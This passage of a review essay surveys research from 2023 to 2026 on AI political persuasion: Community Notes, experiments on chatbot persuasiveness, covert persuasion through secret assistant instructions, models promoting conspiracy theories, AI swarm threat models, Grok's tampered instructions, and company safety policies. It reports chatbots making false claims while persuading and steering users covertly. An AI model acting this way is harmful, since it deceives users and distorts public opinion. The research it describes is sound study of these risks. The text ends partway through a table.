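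The Community Notes that appear on X are generally good. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes on posts about Covid-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. In a survey experiment, Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs (2024) found that Americans trusted notes that gave context more than they trusted simple warning labels.

Notes also slow the spread of posts. Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and compared those that received a visible note with a combination of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%, likes by about 44% and views by about 14%. Over a post's whole life, the note reduced reposts by only 11–12% and views by about 6%. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts had typically happened before the note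 appeared.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025), a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. The average wait for publication fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in early 2025, although a few very late notes probably inflate both figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the note to everyone in 74% of cases.

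The requirement for agreement causes much of this delay and waste. It keeps one political camp from using notes to attack its opponents, but it works worst on divisive subjects, where people who normally disagree seldom rate the same note as helpful. In July 2025 X started letting AI systems propose notes, though people still decide which ones appear. That could speed up the writing, but raters will also have to judge more notes.

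### Platforms as gatekeepers

Other platforms have copied the notes, sometimes in place of professional fact-checkers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes. By September, according to the company, volunteers had written about 15,000 notes and it had published about 6% of them. TikTok introduced its own version that summer but kept its fact-checkers.

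Platforms also decide how many people see a post. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations. Users who switched to it from the chronological feed moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump, but did not change their party.

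Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. While using it, people had started following conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so the activists' posts still appeared in their feeds. Anyone on X could publish an answer to the activists, but the platform's owner decided how prominently to show it.

Outsiders now find it harder to check such decisions. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track which posts were spreading. Much of the evidence on trolls, false news and hate speech therefore predates these changes, and researchers could not easily repeat the studies today.

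## Persuasion by AI systems, 2023–2026

A chatbot can talk with one person for ten minutes and answer each objection as it comes up, unlike the one-off AI-written replies that Bär and colleagues sent on X. Researchers began testing how AI could affect political opinions soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at first with written messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which messages from openly available language models shifted readers' views, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

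Most later experiments used live conversations, and nearly all were survey experiments that paid people to take part.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, a model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

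A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Later training to shape a model's responses could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size and released seven months apart, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

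The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older and much larger GPT-4o. Strong persuasion is therefore not limited to the few companies that can afford the largest models, which makes the entry condition easier to meet for both propagandists and their opponents.

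Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to argue from facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people, since instructing one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political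 Persuasion*) that a bot starts making claims up when it runs out of accurate evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the best methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### How little personalisation added

One of the main fears about AI persuasion has been personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model each participant's initial opinion and reasons. They also trained models on conversations containing this information and nine other facts, such as age, ideology and party, and used the same data to choose the most promising replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

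Argyle, Busby and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the United States in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), where neither targeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The best-known contrary result comes from Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without that information, its lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. But the fact that only one of these results was significant is weak evidence that the information caused the difference, and Hackenburg's team tested the question on far more people.

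A chatbot without a personal profile can still respond to what the person says, so the experiments measure only what a profile adds to an already responsive conversation. The profiles also contained little information. None of these trials tested an assistant that had handled someone's email and discussed their worries for several years, which would have far more information than an opinion score and nine facts.

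### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

People's views of a policy may be easier to change than their views of a famous politician. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts.

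Conversations with AI chatbots raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The shift is small, but they put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. About a third of the shift remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than personality.

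The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. They were largest, at more than 10 points, among about 500 Massachusetts residents who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, whereas few had thought much about psychedelics.

Lin and colleagues' experiment also tests symmetry, because each side had its own chatbot. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters towards Harris. Both influenced opponents more than existing supporters, as Fox News and MSNBC did in Martin and Yurukoglu's model. But in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims and still persuaded people.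 Each participant talked to only one side, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if they had then talked to the other candidate's chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### AI against expert human persuaders

If AI only matched a good human campaigner, it would make campaigning cheaper without changing how persuasive it could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with increasingly skilled people. They ran a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose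 median career experience was about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

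The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it sent replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the restriction, its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

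The comparison therefore tests typing speed as well as argument. The platform stopped everyone from pasting text and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could give its volunteers a library of prepared replies, which might close part of the gap. But it would still have to pay or recruit them, and each could hold only a few conversations at once.

Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This weakens the hope that the better case will win on its merits, since a side with few true arguments can add false ones.

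Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people who answered a follow-up survey. The human persuaders' influence had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote or give money. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in a second.

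The chatbots that did most to change opinions about a petition were different from those that collected the most signatures for it. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. Asking people to plan how and when they would act got more signatures, and combining all the strategies got the most. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already had.

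Most studies of AI persuasion measure only opinions, so they may miss some of what a campaign could gain by mobilising people who already agree with it. Propagandists and their opponents can both do this, but their efforts would cancel out only if both had equal numbers of sympathisers.

Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes very little effort. The stakes were also low in the charity test in the study of expert persuaders, where participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. People who talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

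### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Companies that run popular chatbots could try to persuade users by secretly changing the chatbots' instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and image features like those of ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

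- One group had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- A control group had the ordinary assistant.
- The third group also had the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. If views are treated as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant, and the open conversation produced a shift of about 21 points.

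Open and covert persuasion can also be compared using the persuasion rate, the measure used for radio and television. Everyone assigned to the open conversation was meant to hear the argument, so a 21-point shift implies a rate of at least 21%. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assigned argument at least once, so a 1-point shift implies a rate of about 2% or a little more.

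Low exposure was the main obstacle. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics for all participants. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

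The effect was not much larger among people who did hear the argument. Velez and colleagues estimate it at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose usual conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but did not change their views more. The covert remarks, made in passing in chats about subjects such as household bills, were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the ten-minute open conversation.

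Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect had faded at the rate in the 2025 British study, about 0.14 standard deviations would have remained after a month, still about four times the covert effect.

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more of them. It might also be less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people who suspect a chatbot of bias are harder to persuade.

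The experiment could overstate or understate the effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. They also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so covert persuasion on abortion or immigration would probably have less effect. But they deliberately kept their instructions modest, allowing the assistant to raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation, and they did not train it to persuade, whereas Hackenburg's team did train other models to do so. A company could also slant answers on many subjects for several years. An effect of 0.034 could matter in a very close election if a large share of voters used the assistant.

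### Lowering and raising belief in conspiracy theories

Early evidence on AI conversations seemed to favour counter-speech. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. In a review cited by Velez and colleagues, the average reduction across nine such trials was 0.45 standard deviations.

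In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why this works by changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. Telling participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, or halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, the average reduction in belief fell from 10.9 to 3.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

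A single tailored message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. This suggests that a human with the right facts could do much of what an AI persuader does, although few people know enough about every theory to supply those facts. The experiments could reliably detect only large differences between conditions, so some features that seemed not to matter may have had small effects.

The same ability can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that had instructions either to promote it or to argue against it. The table shows the average change in belief, again on a scale of 0 to 100:

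| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie moved people about as much when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, so the truth had no built-in advantage on average. It did have an advantage in producing large shifts. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

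Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds but barely changed the effect of debunking one. When the model tried to make an accurate case for the theory, it refused or ended up arguing against it in about 15% of the conversations. But it could still mislead people by choosing accurate claims selectively, so checking each sentence would have missed some of the deception.

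GPT-5.2, the fourth recent model in the trial, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three generally followed the instruction, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made for the theories were false. An AI company's training of its model therefore determines whether propagandists and counter-speakers can use it equally well. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

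After hearing the case against a conspiracy theory, the proportion of participants who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for a theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. The posts were hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread real conspiracy theories. If people behave the same way on real networks, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less from person to person than corrections would.

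The trial does not show that persuasion is equally easy in both directions for everyone. Its participants started near the middle of the scale, at about 55, whereas the 2024 study and its follow-up recruited believers, who started at around 80 in the follow-up. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can convince someone who firmly rejects the idea that the moon landings were faked.

### When the same person hears rival AI persuaders

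The equal-access argument depends on what happens when one person hears both sides. No one seems to have published a trial in which two AI campaigners compete for the same voter on a political question. Existing experiments give each participant one persuader and compare the groups, so the claim that rival AI campaigns will cancel each other out is still a guess.

The closest test of counter-speech comes at the end of Costello and Pelrine's trial. After a model with its safeguards removed had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Most older experiments on corrections had weaker results, with part of the original false belief surviving. But the correction in this trial had advantages that an opponent would rarely have. It came within minutes, reached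 everyone who had heard the false claims, and began with a statement that the first AI had misled them.

Computer scientists have studied debates between AI systems to see whether people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) used claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which people already had opinions. Participants judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing one.

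*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave one AI debater a true statement to defend and its rival a false one. Both wrote their arguments at the same time because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. Debate helped people correct their judgments.

These results support Mill and Brandeis more than the persuasion trials do, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The questions had correct answers, the judges' task was to find them, and the rules gave both sides equal space. Voters are not assigned to find a correct answer, and they can stop listening to either side.

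### AI in real campaigns

Propagandists have mainly used AI to write more. Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other publications' articles with a new slant, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study does not show that more people read them. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that five covert operations it had shut down did not appear to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its services.

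Hackenburg and colleagues write in their study of expert persuaders that, by 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were both reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. One of their examples is a case study that the firm Convos published about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The case study is partly advertising for the firm's own work, and no independent study seems to have measured how such messages affect votes.

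Owners of chatbots have also changed what they say, whether deliberately or not. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed almost at once, which fits Velez and colleagues' view that persuasion forceful enough to work is also easy to detect.

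NPR reported in October 2026 that some Americans were asking ChatGPT how to vote in the midterm elections, but such requests seem to be rare. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from the last full week of September 2026, about six weeks before the vote. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that about 0.51% of them (roughly 1,300) concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% (roughly 25) asked for a voting recommendation.

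## What the record implies for threat models of personalised AI persuasion

A threat model sets out who could do harm, by what means and against what defences. Fears about AI persuasion usually concern one of three actors: outsiders who use AI to argue with voters, people who run fake accounts to simulate public opinion, and the company or government that controls a chatbot people already use. Each would upset the balance between propaganda and counter-speech in a different way, so a defence against one may not work against another.

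### Outsiders with cheap AI persuaders

A pressure group or foreign government no longer needs thousands of canvassers to talk to voters one by one. It can download an open model, and in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments extra training made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected AI to shift persuasive power towards people with money, personal data and technical expertise. They also thought opinion could change faster, because someone who can talk to millions of people directly does not have to wait for early converts to persuade others. They thought a ban on commercial use might not help, since it could leave persuasive AI to governments and criminals.

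Opponents can download the same models, so this threat does not break the entry condition. The attention condition is more likely to fail, because a chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it, and a campaign with a big advertising budget can start many more conversations than a small one. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out in their study of expert persuaders that platforms and messaging services verify their users, and will probably do so more strictly as AI improves.

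The closest historical match to personalised AI persuasion is the Reformation pamphlet, which was cheap to produce and open to anyone who could find a printer. Luther's side gained a lead by writing early and in German, while most Catholic replies came in Latin. The first campaign to learn how to start conversations with people using AI could gain a similar lead.

Personalised AI persuasion is harder to answer than a pamphlet because pamphlets were public. A Catholic author could buy Luther's book and answer it point by point. A voter's private conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing public to answer. Each voter may hear different claims, and the other side doesn't know which voters have heard any. In the 2026 trial by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an AI correction undid belief in a conspiracy theory, but the researchers knew exactly who had heard the false claims and could reach them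 within minutes.

Privacy also has a drawback for propagandists. Pamphlets spread through reprinting and through preachers who repeated them to crowds, where listeners could see who else was listening. Someone who receives a call to action in a private chat learns nothing about what their neighbours will do. One-to-one AI persuasion may therefore change beliefs without doing much to help people coordinate.

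### Swarms that simulate public opinion

Fake crowds could produce that coordination effect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories and work towards a shared goal. The accounts vary what they write, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts could be detected because they posted similar things at similar times, which a swarm could avoid.

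People judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it. An AI swarm could plant the same idea in many separate communities, using different slang in each, until both political camps seemed to accept it. It could also harass journalists and politicians until they stopped speaking, which would in practice shut them out of the medium.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning swarms could not simply cancel out malicious ones, because social networks often reward outrage and fear, and honest campaigners will not impersonate or deceive people. The effect condition therefore fails. Even an opponent willing to deceive could not repair the damage, since people who had seen two fake majorities would still not know what their neighbours thought.

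The nearest precedent is the Russian Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues accept that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but take this as evidence that human-run operations are costly and slow. Cost and speed explain only part of the failure, because the agency's posts went overwhelmingly to a small minority of users, mostly strong Republicans, and cheaper posts alone would not have reached a wider audience. A swarm of AI-run accounts that joined other communities and won followers there might do better, but nobody has shown one doing so, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as possibilities.

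The available counts are reassuring but hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated. AI companies that investigated influence operations also found little sign that people shared the material widely. But these counts would miss a successful swarm, because nobody would have flagged it.

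Swarm posts are at least public, so platforms can look for them. Schroeder and colleagues recommend searching for improbable patterns of coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, and letting users hide posts that probably come from a swarm. They doubt platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. They suggest financial penalties, such as removing non-compliant platforms from app stores.

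Propagandists can also write for machines. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The copies seem meant mainly for the software that collects training text for language models. If this works, outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without the consent of the company that runs it.

### The company that controls the chatbot

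A company can change its chatbot's answers far more easily than outsiders can. For example, Grok's posts about "white genocide" in South Africa followed a change that someone made to its instructions for X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, and lasted a few hours. When a user asked why, Grok replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI", as SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed the change. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the company said that someone had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, against company policy.

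xAI did not say who was responsible. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of promoting genocide against white people. The company told users that the change had bypassed its normal review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

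xAI then published Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction that seemed to have encouraged it, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Published instructions help outsiders to find the cause of such behaviour, but they do not prevent it. Nor do they reveal a slant that a company has built in through training.

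When a chatbot's owner steers it, the entry condition fails, because nobody else can write the chatbot's instructions. The closest match is German radio in 1933, when Hitler's government took over transmitters and an audience that others had built. People had bought their sets for music and news, much as people now open a chatbot for help with work or cooking, and the government could use that habit for politics.

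The parallel fails in three ways, two of which favour today's public. Chatbot users can switch to a rival, and few of their conversations offer an opportunity for political persuasion. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3% immigration and 0.7% the war in Iran. Anthropic's figure for Claude in late September 2026 is higher, at about 5.75% of American conversations, but it includes any that touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

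Propaganda is harder to counter when it is delivered privately. Everyone in Germany could hear the same speech, so opponents knew what they would have had to answer. A chatbot can tell each user something different. Users caught Grok within hours partly because it was replying publicly on X, where thousands of people could compare its answers. A more tactfully worded version of the same instruction in a private assistant might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

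Velez and colleagues' covert arguments about basic income had little effect, but a smaller experiment they ran earlier had a larger one. They paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments in the later trial, and about 0.10 remained after three weeks. This suggests that a company has most influence over questions that users bring up themselves, where it need only slant the answer.

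Velez and colleagues recommend that independent auditors regularly put the same questions to chatbots and watch for political changes in the replies. This should catch steering that affects everyone, but it could miss instructions that apply only to certain users, such as undecided voters in one state, unless auditors can imitate those users convincingly.

### An illustration of reach

A simple formula shows how much these failures of entry and attention matter:

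net shift = reach A × effect A − reach B × effect B

Reach is the share of the public that talks to a side's persuader, and effect is the average number of points a conversation moves opinion on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures below are hypothetical. Each side's conversations move opinion by an average of 5 points, and side A always reaches 30% of the public.

| Situation | Side A's gain | Side B's gain | Net shift towards A |
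|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reach | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 0 points |
| The gatekeeper bars side B | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 0% × 5 = 0 | 1.5 points |
| Side A has three times the reach | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 | 1.0 point |

A three-to-one lead in reach therefore gives side A two thirds of the benefit of a monopoly without silencing side B. To match A, B would have to move each person it reaches by 15 points instead of 5.

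Better technology alone probably could not close that gap in reach. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with experts, AI moved opinion by about 12.8 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. If one side's canvassers reached 30% of the public and the other side's AI reached 10%, the canvassers would move overall opinion by about 2.1 points and the AI by about 1.3. The anti-smoking messages of 1967–1970 seem to have outdone the cigarette commercials with a third of the airtime, but they gave viewers true and fairly new information about their own health.

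The formula leaves out fading, coordination effects and the number of people each side has left to convince. It also assumes that hearing one side does not change how people respond to the other. Opinions can also move when the net shift is zero. If A and B each talk to a different 30% of the public, average opinion stays the same, but the two groups end up 10 points further apart.

### Is attention too scarce for AI to matter?

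Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, judged fears that generative AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation to be overblown. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon worked, they argued that AI does little to improve the systems that deliver targeted messages, and that most recipients ignore those messages. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later made a similar argument about voting.

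*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalises the argument. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more influence than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience. Hackenburg and colleagues, who study persuasiveness, accept that quantity may matter more.

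The 2023 case rested partly on the claim that nobody had shown AI would make content more persuasive. Experiments have since shown that it can. The argument about attention has held up better. In a trial by Velez and colleagues that was designed to make the subject come up, two fifths of the covert group never encountered it. The sceptics were also largely right about personalisation, which added less than half a point in the biggest experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence mixed, with gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

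Those who worry more point out that some AI products already have people's attention. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had gained 660 million users by 2020. According to the company's own study, its conversations averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion that asks its user about a televised debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive. The share of consumers worldwide who use chatbots for news also rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to a survey cited in Liu and Zhu's *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026).

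Scarce attention is therefore a good reason to doubt that many unknown campaigners with chatbots will transform politics, but it offers little reassurance about the owners of popular chatbots. If exposure matters more than skill, whoever already has the audience will have the most influence, as happened when one side controlled the radio.

### Company and official policy

AI companies' safety policies deal mainly with outsiders who misuse their models. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, originally one of the core dangers, from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI said it would instead manage the risk through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might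 now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three levels of danger for the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI) but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use a model after release instead of testing its persuasiveness beforehand.

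Google DeepMind has gone further towards testing. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The company also calls this threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) describes trials that randomly assign people to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model without such instructions or no AI, and then measure their attitudes and actions. The current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes manipulation as misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

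A company's monitoring can catch an outside group that uses its model to run fake accounts, but it offers little protection if the company itself is steering the model's answers, because the monitors would work for the people responsible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found mixed evidence for every proposed defence. Training a model to be truthful requires someone to define truth, and can accidentally teach the model to deceive more subtly. Rules strict enough to prevent manipulation would probably also make AI less useful for teaching. The report, published in February 2026, found little evidence that education about AI protects people. Two trials later that year tested the effects of warnings.

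### Disclosures and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and what they saw before and during the conversation varied at random.

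| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
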